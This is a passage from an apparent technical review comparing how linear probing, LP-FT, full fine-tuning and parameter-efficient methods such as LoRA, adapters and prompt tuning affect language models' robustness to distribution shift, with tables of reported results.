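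The result reverses when the unfamiliar texts come from the same source but belong to new categories. With the pretrained features, 94% of news stories on topics absent from the training data were mistaken for familiar texts, compared with 47% after fine-tuning. Uppaal and colleagues attribute both results to pretrained features grouping texts by source and fine-tuned features grouping them by label. After fine-tuning, texts from another source end up among the clusters for the known labels.

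Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, found the same trade-off and tested whether LP-FT avoids it. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar texts that passed as familiar, averaged over four pairs of datasets in each column, so lower is better:

| Features | Same task, new source | Same source, new categories |
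|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 29.9 | 70.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.0 | 33.9 |
| Full fine-tuning, head learning rate ten times higher | 76.2 | 31.6 |
| LP-FT | 60.3 | 41.6 |

LP-FT recovered about two fifths of what full fine-tuning had lost on new sources, but lost some of full fine-tuning's gain on new categories. We would expect this if LP-FT keeps the features closer to their pretrained state. Chen and colleagues also trained probes to predict two properties unrelated to sentiment: the length of a sentence and whether two neighboring words had been swapped. As they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, the probes became less accurate at about the same time as detection got worse.

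These results show that features change and that LP-FT partly prevents this, but they are weak evidence about accuracy. An IMDb review is about twelve times as long as an SST-2 sentence, so length is very useful for identifying a text's source but barely helps predict its sentiment. A model whose features no longer reflect length may label both kinds of review just as well. It might even do better, since a classifier needs features that depend only on sentiment to work across sources.

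### Why a larger head protects the features

Kumar and colleagues attributed the success of LP-FT to the direction of the probed head, which already suits the pretrained features. In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato found that the size of the head's weights matters too. Their analysis applies to deep networks such as RoBERTa, but it is approximate because it treats fine-tuning as a single step of gradient descent and assumes that each weight's effect on the output stays constant.

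Write the model as f(x) = V g(x) + b, where g(x) is the feature vector, the matrix V is the head, with one row per label, and b is a constant for each label. One training step then changes the features and the scores of any text x as follows:

change in features = η × Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ

change in scores = η × Σᵢ [ P(x, xᵢ) + F(x, xᵢ) ] δᵢ

- η is the learning rate, and the sums run over the training examples xᵢ.
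- δᵢ is the error on example i, which is the correct label (1 for the right label and 0 for the others) minus the predicted probabilities.
- V₀ is the head at the start of fine-tuning.
- K(x, xᵢ) measures how strongly training on xᵢ affects the features of x, as the overlap between inputs did in the linear model.
- P(x, xᵢ) = (g₀(x) · g₀(xᵢ) + 1) I, where g₀ gives the pretrained features and I is the identity matrix. Pretraining fixes this part, and it is the same in linear probing.
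- F(x, xᵢ) = V₀ K(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ. This part exists only because the features can change.

The head appears once in the formula for the features and twice in F. If the head is ten times larger and everything else is fixed, one step moves the features ten times as far but changes the scores through F a hundred times as much. Training only has to correct the scores, so it can do so with about a tenth of the feature movement. For example, raising a score by 2 requires a feature to rise by 2 if its head weight is 1, but only by 0.02 if the weight is 100.

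Linear probing makes the head large because the usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the correct label's probability rises, and scaling up the head makes the model more confident without changing which label it chooses. If two labels have scores of 1 and −1, the model gives the first a probability of 88%. Tripling the head changes the scores to 3 and −3 and raises that probability to 99.8%. Full fine-tuning can also reduce the loss by improving the features, but linear probing can change only the head. RoBERTa's pretrained features probably add to the effect, because the feature vectors of different Amazon reviews point in almost the same direction (their average cosine similarity is 0.996, where 1 means identical directions). The head needs large weights to turn such small differences into clear scores.

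The measurements fit this account well. On Amazon reviews, linear probing increased the size of the head from about 1 to 120, while full fine-tuning left it at about 1. Full fine-tuning moved the features of these reviews by an average distance of 19.4, compared with 2.3 for LP-FT. In four other tasks, F accounted for about a fifth of the initial change in scores when the head was random, and for at least 99% after probing.

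Some of the difference on Amazon may be due to the learning rate, because Tomihari and Sato chose it separately for each method, and the rate for LP-FT was ten times lower. But on RTE, a small natural language inference dataset, both methods used the same rate, and the features still moved 21.2 with full fine-tuning and 3.3 with LP-FT. The researchers also rescaled the starting head by factors from 0.1 to 100. Larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes, even when the head was random, so a large head can protect the features without being accurate. Among large heads, probed ones still generally protected the features better than random ones, except on CB, a dataset with only 225 training examples.

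A large head makes a model overconfident. For example, the model may be right on fewer than 90% of the predictions to which it gives a probability of 90%. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 13.6 points after full fine-tuning and 18.9 after LP-FT. On RTE, the two methods had almost the same average gap, but the largest gap at any level of confidence was 64 points for LP-FT and 53 for full fine-tuning.

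Temperature scaling fixes most of this. It divides all the scores by one number, the temperature, chosen on held-out data, which amounts to shrinking the head after training. The highest score stays the highest, so accuracy does not change. On BoolQ it cut the average gap to 1.8 points for full fine-tuning and 2.4 for LP-FT, and on RTE it cut LP-FT's largest gap from 64 points to 14. It barely helped on CB, where only 25 examples were available to choose the temperature. These figures are all for familiar text, and a temperature that suits Amazon reviews may well be wrong for tweets, on which the model makes many more mistakes.

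### The test on Amazon reviews

Tomihari and Sato also measured OOD accuracy, using the sentiment task from Yuan and colleagues' BOSS benchmark. They trained RoBERTa-base, the smaller version of RoBERTa, on 3,000 Amazon reviews, a tenth as many as Yuan and colleagues used. They then tested it on 1,000 texts each from Amazon, the SemEval tweets, SST-5 (sentences from film reviews) and DynaSent (built to be hard for existing models). They also tried LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, both with a new head and after linear probing. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over five random seeds. The last column averages the three OOD sets.

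| Method | Amazon (ID) | DynaSent | SemEval | SST-5 | OOD mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83.0 ± 0.0 | 42.7 ± 0.1 | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 56.8 ± 0.1 | 49.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 88.7 ± 1.6 | 44.3 ± 1.1 | 52.2 ± 1.8 | 72.5 ± 1.3 | 56.4 |
| LoRA | 86.1 ± 2.2 | 46.7 ± 1.7 | 55.3 ± 2.9 | 72.9 ± 1.8 | 58.3 |
| LP-FT | 88.9 ± 1.0 | 45.4 ± 0.8 | 52.0 ± 2.7 | 73.8 ± 1.1 | 57.1 |
| Linear probing, then LoRA | 88.2 ± 2.0 | 43.4 ± 1.5 | 48.8 ± 3.2 | 72.3 ± 1.3 | 54.8 |

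Linear probing did worst on the OOD average, by five points or more, although it does not distort the features at all. In Kumar and colleagues' image experiments, it had beaten full fine-tuning by seven points. Most of the deficit here comes from SST-5, where it was 16 points behind full fine-tuning, probably because the pretrained features of RoBERTa-base are not good enough in the theory's sense, which requires that a linear head can predict the answer from them. Linear probing was also almost six points behind on Amazon reviews, and on RTE it scored 58%, not much better than guessing. Similarly, in one of Uppaal and colleagues' comparisons, linear probing reached 61% on familiar text after 100 passes over the data, while full fine-tuning reached 86% in ten.

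The theorem's main practical prediction, that frozen features should do better under a large shift, therefore fails for a common language model on a common task. This doesn't refute the theorem, which implies little when the features are poor.

Tomihari and Sato point out that LP-FT had a higher OOD average than full fine-tuning, but the difference was only 0.7 points, smaller than the standard deviation between seeds on any of the three OOD sets. On the tweets, LP-FT was slightly behind. The corresponding gain on images was almost ten points. LP-FT at least does not seem to hurt performance on familiar text. On eight other language tasks, it beat full fine-tuning on five, tied on one, and trailed by less than a point on two. Both methods scored about 87% on a further task, sorting sentences from medical abstracts.

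The results for LoRA are harder to reconcile with the theory. The next table sets OOD accuracy beside the average distance that the features moved from their pretrained values:

| Method | Movement, Amazon | Movement, OOD sets | OOD movement as a share of Amazon movement | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0 | 0 | – | 49.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 19.4 | 17.7 | 91% | 56.4 |
| LoRA | 11.6 | 7.7 | 66% | 58.3 |
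| LP-FT | 2.3 | 2.2 | 95% | 57.1 |
| Linear probing, then LoRA | 2.2 | 2.2 | 97% | 54.8 |

The results suggest that small feature changes are not enough for good OOD accuracy. LP-FT and probing followed by LoRA moved the features by almost the same distance, but probing followed by LoRA scored 2.2 points lower and had the lowest OOD average of the four methods that change the features. LoRA with a new random head moved the features three to five times as far and scored 3.5 points higher than probing followed by LoRA. On the tweets alone the difference was 6.5 points, which is hard to explain by the choice of seeds.

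The theory also fits the results poorly when we measure how unevenly the features move. This may be the measure that matters, since the theory attributes the damage to features changing for familiar text but not for unfamiliar text. Full fine-tuning moved the OOD features 91% as far as the ID ones, close to what Kumar and colleagues had seen in images. LoRA moved the features by far the most unevenly, and it had the best OOD accuracy.

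Average distance is a crude measure, because features can move equally far in a harmful or a useful direction. Tomihari and Sato therefore also measured how well the features separate the three labels, by comparing the distances between labels with the spread within each. LP-FT separated the labels better than full fine-tuning on DynaSent (2.20 against 2.03), but slightly worse on the tweets and on SST-5. Tomihari and Sato nonetheless write that the features separate the labels better on OOD text after LP-FT, and conclude that LP-FT learns more robust features.

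The experiment has only five methods, one model and one training set, so it cannot rule out that distortion plays some part. It does show that LP-FT can limit feature movement as its supporters claim, reducing it by almost 90%, and still have very little effect on accuracy.

Training the head first may still be worthwhile for other reasons. On SST-2 and MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task, LoRA with a random head failed to learn. It scored 50.9% and 68.4% in every run, as if it gave every example the same label. After linear probing, it scored 94.2% and 87.8%.

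### Keeping the head from pretraining

In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) avoided using a new head. They added a phrase such as "This movie is" and a blank to each review, and had the pretrained head fill in the blank. The model's prediction is positive if a word like "great" scores higher for the blank than its negative counterpart. They trained all the weights, so this is still full fine-tuning.

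They compared this with fine-tuning from a random head and with LP-FT on five sets of reviews, four about films and one about Amazon products. They trained RoBERTa on 1,000 examples from each set and tested it on all five, which gives five ID results and 20 OOD results for each method. The paper's own averages mix the two. Separated, they are as follows, in percent:

| Method | ID mean | OOD mean |
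|---|---|---|
| New random head | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| LP-FT | 91.8 | 87.4 |
| Head from pretraining | 91.6 | 89.2 |

Keeping the old head raised out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy by 2.5 points over a random head. The gain appears in all 20 OOD comparisons, though some are tiny. In-distribution (ID) accuracy hardly changed, so it cannot explain the gain. Training the head first (LP-FT) raised accuracy by only 0.8 points on OOD text and 0.5 on ID text. Tomihari and Sato found similar results with a different set of shifts.

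The shifts are mild, however, since most of the pairs involve two sets of film reviews. One pair has hardly any shift, because the sentences in SST-2 come from the Rotten Tomatoes reviews that serve here as a separate dataset. The model trained on Rotten Tomatoes did better on SST-2 than the model trained on SST-2.

Raman and colleagues investigated the reasons by testing models on adversarial edits, which differ from distribution shift but may share some causes. They used BoolQ and a program that swaps words for near-synonyms until the model makes a mistake. With the usual two-layer random head, the model answered 28.2% of the altered questions correctly. Removing one of the random layers raised this to 37.4%, and LP-FT reached 37.5%. Putting a random layer back into the LP-FT model lowered accuracy to 33.9%, which fits the idea that random weights above the pretrained layers do harm. The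 old head reached 35.9% with one prompt wording, no better than LP-FT, and 42.9% when they averaged the scores over four wordings. The old-head design had no advantage in a network without pretraining, so its benefit depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

In a further experiment, Raman and colleagues replaced the answer words with arbitrary names, such as "jack" and "john". A pretrained model has no reason to link either name with yes or no, so it starts with large errors, which should damage its features according to Kumar and colleagues' theory. But the model got 42.1% of the altered questions right, almost the same as with sensible words. This counts against the suggestion that the damage depends mainly on how well the model can do the task before fine-tuning. Raman and colleagues think filling in a blank helps because it is the same kind of task as pretraining, whichever words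 fill it. They also note that the names involve far fewer unsuitable weights than a new layer would. The result may not carry over from synonym swaps to text from a new source.

*How to Handle Different Types of Out-of-Distribution Scenarios in Computational Argumentation?* (Waldis, Hou and Gurevych, 2023) tested harder and more varied shifts. Its eleven tasks mostly concern arguments, such as deciding whether a sentence supports or opposes a claim. Depending on the task, the test texts covered new topics, came from new kinds of source or were in another language. Performance is measured by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of texts given a label that belong to it) and recall (the share of texts belonging to a label that the model finds). The table gives the average over the eleven tasks for three models, of which DeBERTa-v3 is the newest and strongest. The last column shows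 the score for fine-tuning with a new head when the training and test data came from the same distribution.

| Model | Linear probing | New random head | Head from pretraining | New head, ID training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.3 | 66.8 | 66.4 | 78.9 |
| RoBERTa | 58.4 | 69.1 | 71.3 | 80.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 63.0 | 72.3 | 74.6 | 82.2 |

Frozen features again did much worse than full fine-tuning in 32 of the 33 combinations of model and task. The exception was DeBERTa-v3 on a task that combines three datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another, where frozen features scored 58.0 and full fine-tuning 55.6. This fits the theory, which predicts that frozen features do better when the model is good and the shift is large. DeBERTa-v3 had the best features of the three models, and full fine-tuning on this task fell to 55.6 from 95.4 when the training and test data matched.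 But the same model did worse with frozen features (23.4 against 29.6) on another task with a very large drop, judging the stance of texts from social media, news and debates, and one exception in 33 could easily be chance.

The old head raised the average by a little over two points for RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3, about as much as in Raman and colleagues' experiment. This closed roughly a fifth of the gap to models trained on matching data. The old head did not help BERT. Waldis and colleagues think this is because BERT was also pretrained to judge whether one passage follows another, whereas the models that gained most were pretrained only on word-level tasks. Among the other models they tested, ALBERT, whose pretraining also included a sentence-level task, gained little or nothing.

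The gains were also uneven across tasks. For DeBERTa-v3, two fifths of the total gain came from a single task, deciding whether an argument is for, against or neutral on a topic absent from the training data. F1 on that task rose from 64.0 to 74.6, and the prompted model had scored 40.3 before any fine-tuning. On product reviews, where the prompted model had scored 61.9, the old head added less than a point. RoBERTa gained nine points on the arguments and none on the reviews, although its untrained score on the reviews was 80.5. If the old head helped by starting the model close to the right answers, the gains should have been largest where the untrained model was already good, but they were not. This agrees with Raman and colleagues' experiment with arbitrary names, though the comparison is not clean because the reviews left less room for improvement.

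Waldis and colleagues did find that the two kinds of fine-tuning affect the features differently. They plotted DeBERTa-v3's features for the task with the large gain. Texts stayed grouped by topic up to the last layers when the model kept its old head, but the grouping disappeared from every layer when it was given a new one. The old head therefore seems to preserve more of what pretraining put into the features, which fits the theory. But features that keep the old topics apart have no obvious use in judging arguments on new topics, so the preserved grouping may be a side effect of gentler training and not the reason for the better scores.

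## What do prefix tuning, adapters and LoRA leave unchanged, and did early studies find them more robust?

Linear probing leaves the pretrained features unchanged, but it did badly on most of the language tasks in the previous section because training only a new head was not enough. As a compromise, parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) freezes most or all of the pretrained weights and trains a small set of parameters that alter how the model processes text. Researchers developed these methods mainly to save memory, since a firm with a hundred tasks can then store one large model and a hundred small additions. In 2021, several papers reported that these methods also did better than full fine-tuning on unfamiliar text.

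### Four ways to add trainable numbers

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, which use attention to pass information between tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. A token's attention output is a weighted average of the values of the tokens it can see, with more weight on values whose keys better match its query. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) placed a few extra keys and values before the text at every layer and trained only those. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, and its keys and values have 1,024 numbers each, so a prefix of five positions has 5 × 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 245,760 trainable numbers, compared with about 350 million in the model itself.

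*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) shows that the prefix blends something new into each attention output:

new output = (1 − λ) × old output + λ × weighted average of the prefix values

Here λ is the share of a token's attention that goes to the prefix. Suppose λ is 0.2, one entry of the old output is 2, and the same entry of the prefix average is 7. The new entry is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3. Both λ and the prefix average depend on the token's query, so the same prefix affects different texts differently.

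Prompt tuning is simpler because it trains extra vectors only at the input, where the model normally receives one vector per token (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021, *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*). These vectors work like the words of an instruction, except that training can give them values that match no real word. The model's frozen layers compute everything above the input. For the largest T5 model, a prompt of 100 vectors has 409,600 numbers, compared with the model's 11 billion weights.

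Adapters are small networks inserted between the frozen layers. In the original design, from *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019), each Transformer layer gets two. An adapter receives a vector h, compresses it to a few numbers, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result to the original size and adds it to h. He, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adapter-based Tuning for Pretrained Language Model Adaptation*, write this as

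h′ = h + f₂(tanh(f₁(h)))

where f₁ compresses and f₂ expands. If the weights of f₁ and f₂ are close to zero, h passes through almost unchanged.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes a weight matrix W and trains a correction to it, BA, which is the product of two thin matrices (Hu, Shen and colleagues, *LoRA*, 2021). If W is 1,024 by 1,024, full fine-tuning trains 1,048,576 numbers. With a rank of 8, A is 8 by 1,024 and B is 1,024 by 8, so LoRA trains 16,384 numbers, or 1.6% as many. A reduces the input to eight numbers, and B turns those into a change in the output. A starts at random values and B at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before. Merging BA into W after training gives a model of the original size and speed.

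The table compares the methods for one Transformer layer of width 1,024, with typical settings:

| Method | Trainable numbers in the layer |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning (attention and feed-forward matrices) | 12,582,912 |
| Two adapters that compress to 64 numbers | 264,320 |
| LoRA of rank 8 on the query and value matrices | 32,768 |
| Prefix of 10 positions | 20,480 |
| Prompt of 100 vectors | 0 (102,400 at the input) |

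### Frozen weights do not freeze the features

Prefix tuning, adapters and LoRA all keep the pretrained weights, so removing the added parameters restores the original model exactly. But while those parameters are in place, the model's features can change for any input. Li and Liang point out that every activation to the right of a prefix depends on it. An adapter changes the vectors that all later layers receive, and LoRA changes the result of a matrix multiplication applied to every input.

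LoRA can even change features that full fine-tuning would leave alone. In the linear theory of Kumar and colleagues, a step of full fine-tuning on an example x changes the features of another input u in proportion to their overlap, x · u. Under LoRA, the first step changes only B, and the features of u change in proportion to Ax · Au, the overlap after A has compressed both inputs. Because A is random, this overlap is proportional to x · u on average but usually not zero when x and u are at right angles. In the earlier example with two numbers, full fine-tuning on reviews could change only the weight of 0.6 on review praise, not the 0.8 on tweet praise. Under LoRA, if A is (1, −0.5) and B has grown to 0.4, the weights become 1.0 and 0.6, so training on reviews has also made the feature less sensitive to praise in tweets.

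Even so, LoRA and full fine-tuning are closely related. Tomihari and Sato prove that, in a linear model, LoRA probably follows nearly the same training dynamics as full fine-tuning, except that the part due to changing features is multiplied by a constant. Their bound on this probability is informative only for ranks of about 38 or more, well above those often used. But measurements on RoBERTa agreed with the theorem, and LoRA did change the features, as the Amazon results in the previous section showed.

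He et al. measured how much training with adapters changes BERT's features. They took 5,000 tokens, computed how similar the features of each pair of tokens were before and after training, and correlated the two sets of similarities. Adapters preserved the original similarities better than full fine-tuning at every layer, but not completely. As in other studies of BERT, most of the change was in the layers near the output.

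### New topics in table descriptions and news summaries

Li and Liang tested prefix tuning on WebNLG, a dataset of about 22,000 examples in which a model turns a few database facts into sentences. The training data covered nine categories, such as monuments, and half of the test data came from five others, such as athletes and politicians. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how closely the model's wording matches human-written descriptions.

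| Model and method | Share of weights trained | Familiar categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, full fine-tuning | 100% | 64.2 | 27.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium, top two layers only | 7% | 53.6 | 18.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium, large adapters | 3% | 60.4 | 48.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium, small adapters | 0.1% | 54.5 | 45.1 |
| GPT-2 Medium, prefix tuning | 0.1% | 62.9 | 45.6 |
| GPT-2 Large, full fine-tuning | 100% | 65.3 | 43.1 |
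| GPT-2 Large, prefix tuning | 0.1% | 63.4 | 47.7 |

With GPT-2 Medium, prefix tuning scored 1.3 points below full fine-tuning on familiar categories but 17.9 points above it on new ones. Better in-distribution performance therefore cannot explain the gain on new categories. A randomly initialized head cannot explain it either, because both methods kept the head from pretraining.

With GPT-2 Large, prefix tuning's advantage on new categories was only 4.6 points, because moving to the larger model raised the full fine-tuning score by 15 points and the prefix tuning score by two. Perhaps larger models lose much less under full fine-tuning, or perhaps the smaller model's 27.7 came from an unlucky run or poor settings. Li and Liang tuned the learning rate, batch size and number of passes for each method, but they report repeated runs only for their experiments with very small training sets, so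 the spread between runs is unknown. They quote an earlier result for T5-large, a different pretrained model, which scored 52.8 on the new categories after full fine-tuning. That is higher than any score in the table, so full fine-tuning can produce good results on new categories.

Hu and colleagues later ran LoRA on the same task three times. It scored 46.7 on new categories with GPT-2 Medium and 48.4 with GPT-2 Large, with a standard deviation of less than half a point. This confirms that training a small number of added parameters works well here, but not that full fine-tuning does badly, because Hu and colleagues reused Li and Liang's figures for full fine-tuning.

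BLEU also doesn't show what kind of mistakes the models made. On new categories, Li and Liang saw that prefix tuning more often left facts out, while full fine-tuning more often got them wrong. For example, in one input Amar Osim was the manager of a football club, but the fully fine-tuned model wrote that one of the club's players managed it.

For summarization, Li and Liang used BART, another pretrained model, and BBC news articles. They measured ROUGE-L, which compares a summary with a human one by the longest sequence of words they share. When the models were trained on news and tested on sport, prefix tuning scored 31.5 and full fine-tuning 30.3. When they were trained on world, UK and business news and tested on other news, such as health and technology, prefix tuning scored 31.5 and full fine-tuning 31.2. These gains are much smaller than those on WebNLG and again come from single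 scores. Prefix tuning did better on new topics even though it scored 1.2 points lower on the dataset's ordinary split, where the topics were familiar. Li and Liang list the training settings for prefix tuning on this task but not for full fine-tuning.

### Question answering and paraphrases

Lester and colleagues compared prompt tuning with full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, using T5 models of five sizes. Prompt tuning was clearly worse with small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew and disappeared at 11 billion weights. The largest model did well even with a single trained vector. Li and Liang had found that training only input vectors was too weak for GPT-2. It scored at most 62.2 BLEU on restaurant descriptions, compared with 69.7 for a full prefix. Prompt tuning is therefore competitive with full fine-tuning only when the model is large.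 All these results are for text similar to the training data.

To test robustness to domain shift, they trained T5 on SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia articles and tested it on six other datasets. The table gives F1, which here measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and its standard deviation over three runs.

| Test set | Source of the text | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | Difference |
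|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (ID) | Wikipedia | 94.9 ± 0.2 | 94.8 ± 0.1 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA | School textbooks | 54.3 ± 3.7 | 66.8 ± 2.9 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | Biomedical articles | 77.9 ± 0.4 | 79.1 ± 0.3 | +1.2 |
| RACE | English exams | 59.8 ± 0.6 | 60.7 ± 0.5 | +0.9 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 ± 0.1 | 88.8 ± 0.2 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC | Film plots | 68.9 ± 0.7 | 67.7 ± 1.1 | −1.2 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 ± 1.7 | 67.1 ± 1.9 | −1.8 |

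The two methods have almost identical ID performance, so the comparison is unusually clean in that respect. Prompt tuning did better by 2.0 points on average over the six OOD sets, but without TextbookQA it was 0.1 points behind. Lester and colleagues interpret the table as showing larger gains under larger shifts, and the results on textbooks and biomedical articles fit that interpretation. However, full fine-tuning did better on film plots, which are also quite unlike Wikipedia.

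Lester and colleagues also trained models to recognize paraphrases on one dataset and tested them on another. After training on QQP, which has pairs of questions from the website Quora, prompt tuning had an accuracy of 76.3% on MRPC, which has pairs of sentences from news articles, and full fine-tuning had 73.1%. When the models were trained on MRPC and tested on QQP, the accuracies were 75.4% and 74.9%, a difference within the spread of the three runs, and full fine-tuning had the higher F1 by 1.2 points. Neither method transferred very well to MRPC. About 68% of its validation pairs are paraphrases, so labeling every pair a paraphrase would give an accuracy of 68% and an F1 of 81.2, the same F1 as full fine-tuning. The paper does not give ID accuracy for these experiments.

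Lester and colleagues put similar effort into tuning the two methods, running 40 trials for prompt tuning and 37 for full fine-tuning. But they chose the settings by SuperGLUE scores, and the best settings for SQuAD or QQP may differ. They also gave T5 another 100,000 steps of pretraining to continue ordinary text before training any prompts, whereas full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE started from the public T5. If they did the same in the shift experiments, the extra pretraining could explain part of the difference in results.

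### Few examples and other languages

He et al. compared adapters with full fine-tuning on RoBERTa-base, using four tasks with between 515 and 4,169 training examples. The tasks included classifying the reasons for citations in scientific papers and recognizing strongly partisan news. Adapters did better on all four, by 1.2 to 2.5 points and 1.9 on average over five seeds. On four tasks with at least 20,000 examples, the two methods were within half a point of each other. The training and test texts came from the same source, so these results show that adapters had better in-distribution performance when there was little training data. They don't measure robustness to distribution shift, though people sometimes cite them as evidence of it.

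The hyperparameter tuning also favored adapters. He and colleagues took the learning rate for full fine-tuning from earlier work, but tried four learning rates and three sizes for adapters. Such differences in tuning can matter as much as the method. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) found that a gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning closed on one of their models once they used the same search to choose both learning rates.

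The cross-lingual experiments do involve a shift. He and colleagues trained XLM-R, a model pretrained on 100 languages, on English examples only and tested it on other languages. The tasks were labeling parts of speech, finding names of people and places, and natural language inference. The first and third rows give accuracy in percent, and the second gives F1:

| Task | English, full | English, adapters | Other languages, full | Other languages, adapters |
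|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 96.2 | 95.9 | 73.6 | 75.2 |
| Names | 84.6 | 83.9 | 63.3 | 66.0 |
| Inference | 88.3 | 89.2 | 78.6 | 79.4 |

On the first two tasks, adapters scored 1.6 and 2.6 points higher than full fine-tuning in other languages but slightly lower in English, which suggests a real improvement in transfer. On inference they gained 0.8 points in other languages and 0.9 in English, so they may have produced a better model overall. But with 5%, 10% or 20% of the inference data, adapters were slightly behind in English and still 0.4 to 0.9 points ahead in other languages. In these experiments, He and colleagues searched the same learning rates for both methods, using only English data, but they also tuned the adapter size. They report one score per language, with no spread over seeds, and the differences varied a lot between languages. On the names task, adapters gained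 18 points in Urdu and lost 7 in Malay.

He et al. suspect that adapters help here because the model learned the other languages only in pretraining, and adapters preserve more of that knowledge. The evidence that adapters preserve more is mixed, since *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Cross-Lingual Transfer Paradigms* (2023) reports more forgetting with adapters than with full fine-tuning on several datasets.

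### The argument from limited capacity

Lester et al. explained their results by arguing that a frozen model keeps its general understanding of language, and that a small prompt has little room to memorize particular words or accidental correlations in the training data. He et al. similarly argued that full fine-tuning overfits small datasets because it can adjust so many weights. Li and Liang thought that preserving the pretrained weights might help, but called the reason for the gain an open question.

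If limited capacity is the reason, PEFT should have its largest advantage when training data are scarce, because a large model can memorize a small dataset most easily. He and colleagues' results on familiar text fit this, but the paraphrase results do not, because prompt tuning showed a clear gain after training on QQP's 364,000 pairs but not after training on MRPC's 3,700. Very little capacity can also make learning harder. When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3 on only 100 examples of natural language inference, where guessing would score 33%, training input vectors reached 37.6% accuracy and a version of prefix tuning 48.3%, compared with 60.2% for full fine-tuning and 63.8% for LoRA.

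If the argument is right, the advantage should also be larger under larger shifts, where what a model memorized about its training source is less useful. Prefix tuning's advantage was larger on sport than on other news. For languages outside the Indo-European family, which are further from English, the gain from adapters rose from 1.6 to 3.2 points on part-of-speech tagging but fell slightly on the other two tasks.

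The prediction about the number of trainable weights fits the results least well. On the new WebNLG categories, training 3% of GPT-2 Medium's weights as adapters scored higher than training 0.1%, but training only the top two layers, 7% of the weights, scored much lower than training everything. On the four small tasks of He and colleagues, the smallest adapters averaged 77.2, full fine-tuning 78.5, and the largest adapters 80.4. What a method trains and where in the model seem to matter more than how many weights it trains.

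Training only a small number of parameters may not prevent a model from learning shortcuts either. On SuperGLUE, prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning of the largest T5 with over 20,000 times fewer trainable parameters, so those few were evidently enough for the tasks. A shortcut such as "reviews that mention a refund are negative" requires far fewer, because the pretrained model already recognizes the word and training only has to connect it to a label.

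## Does the advantage survive larger and better controlled comparisons?

The studies from 2021 compared a few models at a time, often with a single run of each. Larger and more careful comparisons have mostly found no general gain in robustness from PEFT, and in some tests full fine-tuning did better. They have also found that a badly chosen learning rate or an unlucky run can produce a difference in robustness as large as many of the disputed ones.

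### Over 350 models answering questions

Awadalla and colleagues tested their SQuAD models on 15 OOD test sets, which include all six that Lester and colleagues had used and range from Reddit posts and Amazon reviews to newspaper and medical articles. The models came from eleven families and had between 11 million and 175 billion weights. If a method were more robust than full fine-tuning, its models would lie above the trend line for full fine-tuning.

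In this comparison, models trained with LoRA, prefix tuning or either of two kinds of adapter were neither noticeably more nor noticeably less robust than fully fine-tuned models. This held both for models with a new head that marks where the answer begins and ends in the passage, and for models that used the head from pretraining to write out the answer. The noise method of Aghajanyan and colleagues and FreeLB, both designed to make full fine-tuning more robust, made no noticeable difference either. Both methods slightly disturb the model's input vectors during training, and FreeLB chooses disturbances that increase the model's error.

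The study could have missed a small effect. The paper presents these results as scatter plots, without an effective-robustness value for each method, so "noticeably" is a judgment by eye. Lester and colleagues found an average gain of 2.0 points on six of the 15 datasets. If the other nine showed no difference, the average gain over all 15 would be 0.8 points, which is hard to see among models whose scores differ by tens of points. Awadalla and colleagues also did not test prompt tuning, which Lester and colleagues used. Their results are evidence against a large, general advantage for LoRA, adapters or prefix tuning in question answering, but do not contradict the earlier result.

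The training also differed between methods. With a new head, full fine-tuning made two passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.00003. PEFT made 15 passes at 0.0001, and the researchers kept the version that scored best on validation data. The higher rate is reasonable because PEFT often needs one. But if long training reduces robustness, the extra passes could have cancelled out a real advantage of PEFT. Chance is a less likely explanation for the overall pattern. The researchers ran most fully fine-tuned models only once, but six runs of RoBERTa-large had almost the same effective robustness.

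Whether a model was fine-tuned at all affected robustness much more than which weights were updated. Models that were only prompted, with zero, one or four solved examples, lay well above the trend line. The best model prompted with solved examples matched the average OOD score of the best SQuAD model, although it scored over 10 points lower on SQuAD. Prompting therefore gave a smaller drop between SQuAD and the other datasets, but not a higher score on them.

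When Awadalla et al. fine-tuned GPT models on 16 to 1,024 questions, using more questions improved the SQuAD score but lowered effective robustness. With so few examples, models that kept the pretraining head were also more robust than models with a new one. Raman et al. and Waldis et al. similarly found modest gains from keeping the pretraining head in classification.

The average does not reflect the results on every dataset. On a second set of questions about Wikipedia, every model did nearly as well as on SQuAD, which left little room for a difference in robustness. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with text from Google searches, only GPT-J and the largest OPT model kept their advantage when prompted. All the trained models learned from SQuAD, so a different training set might give different results.

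### Learning rates, checkpoints and seeds
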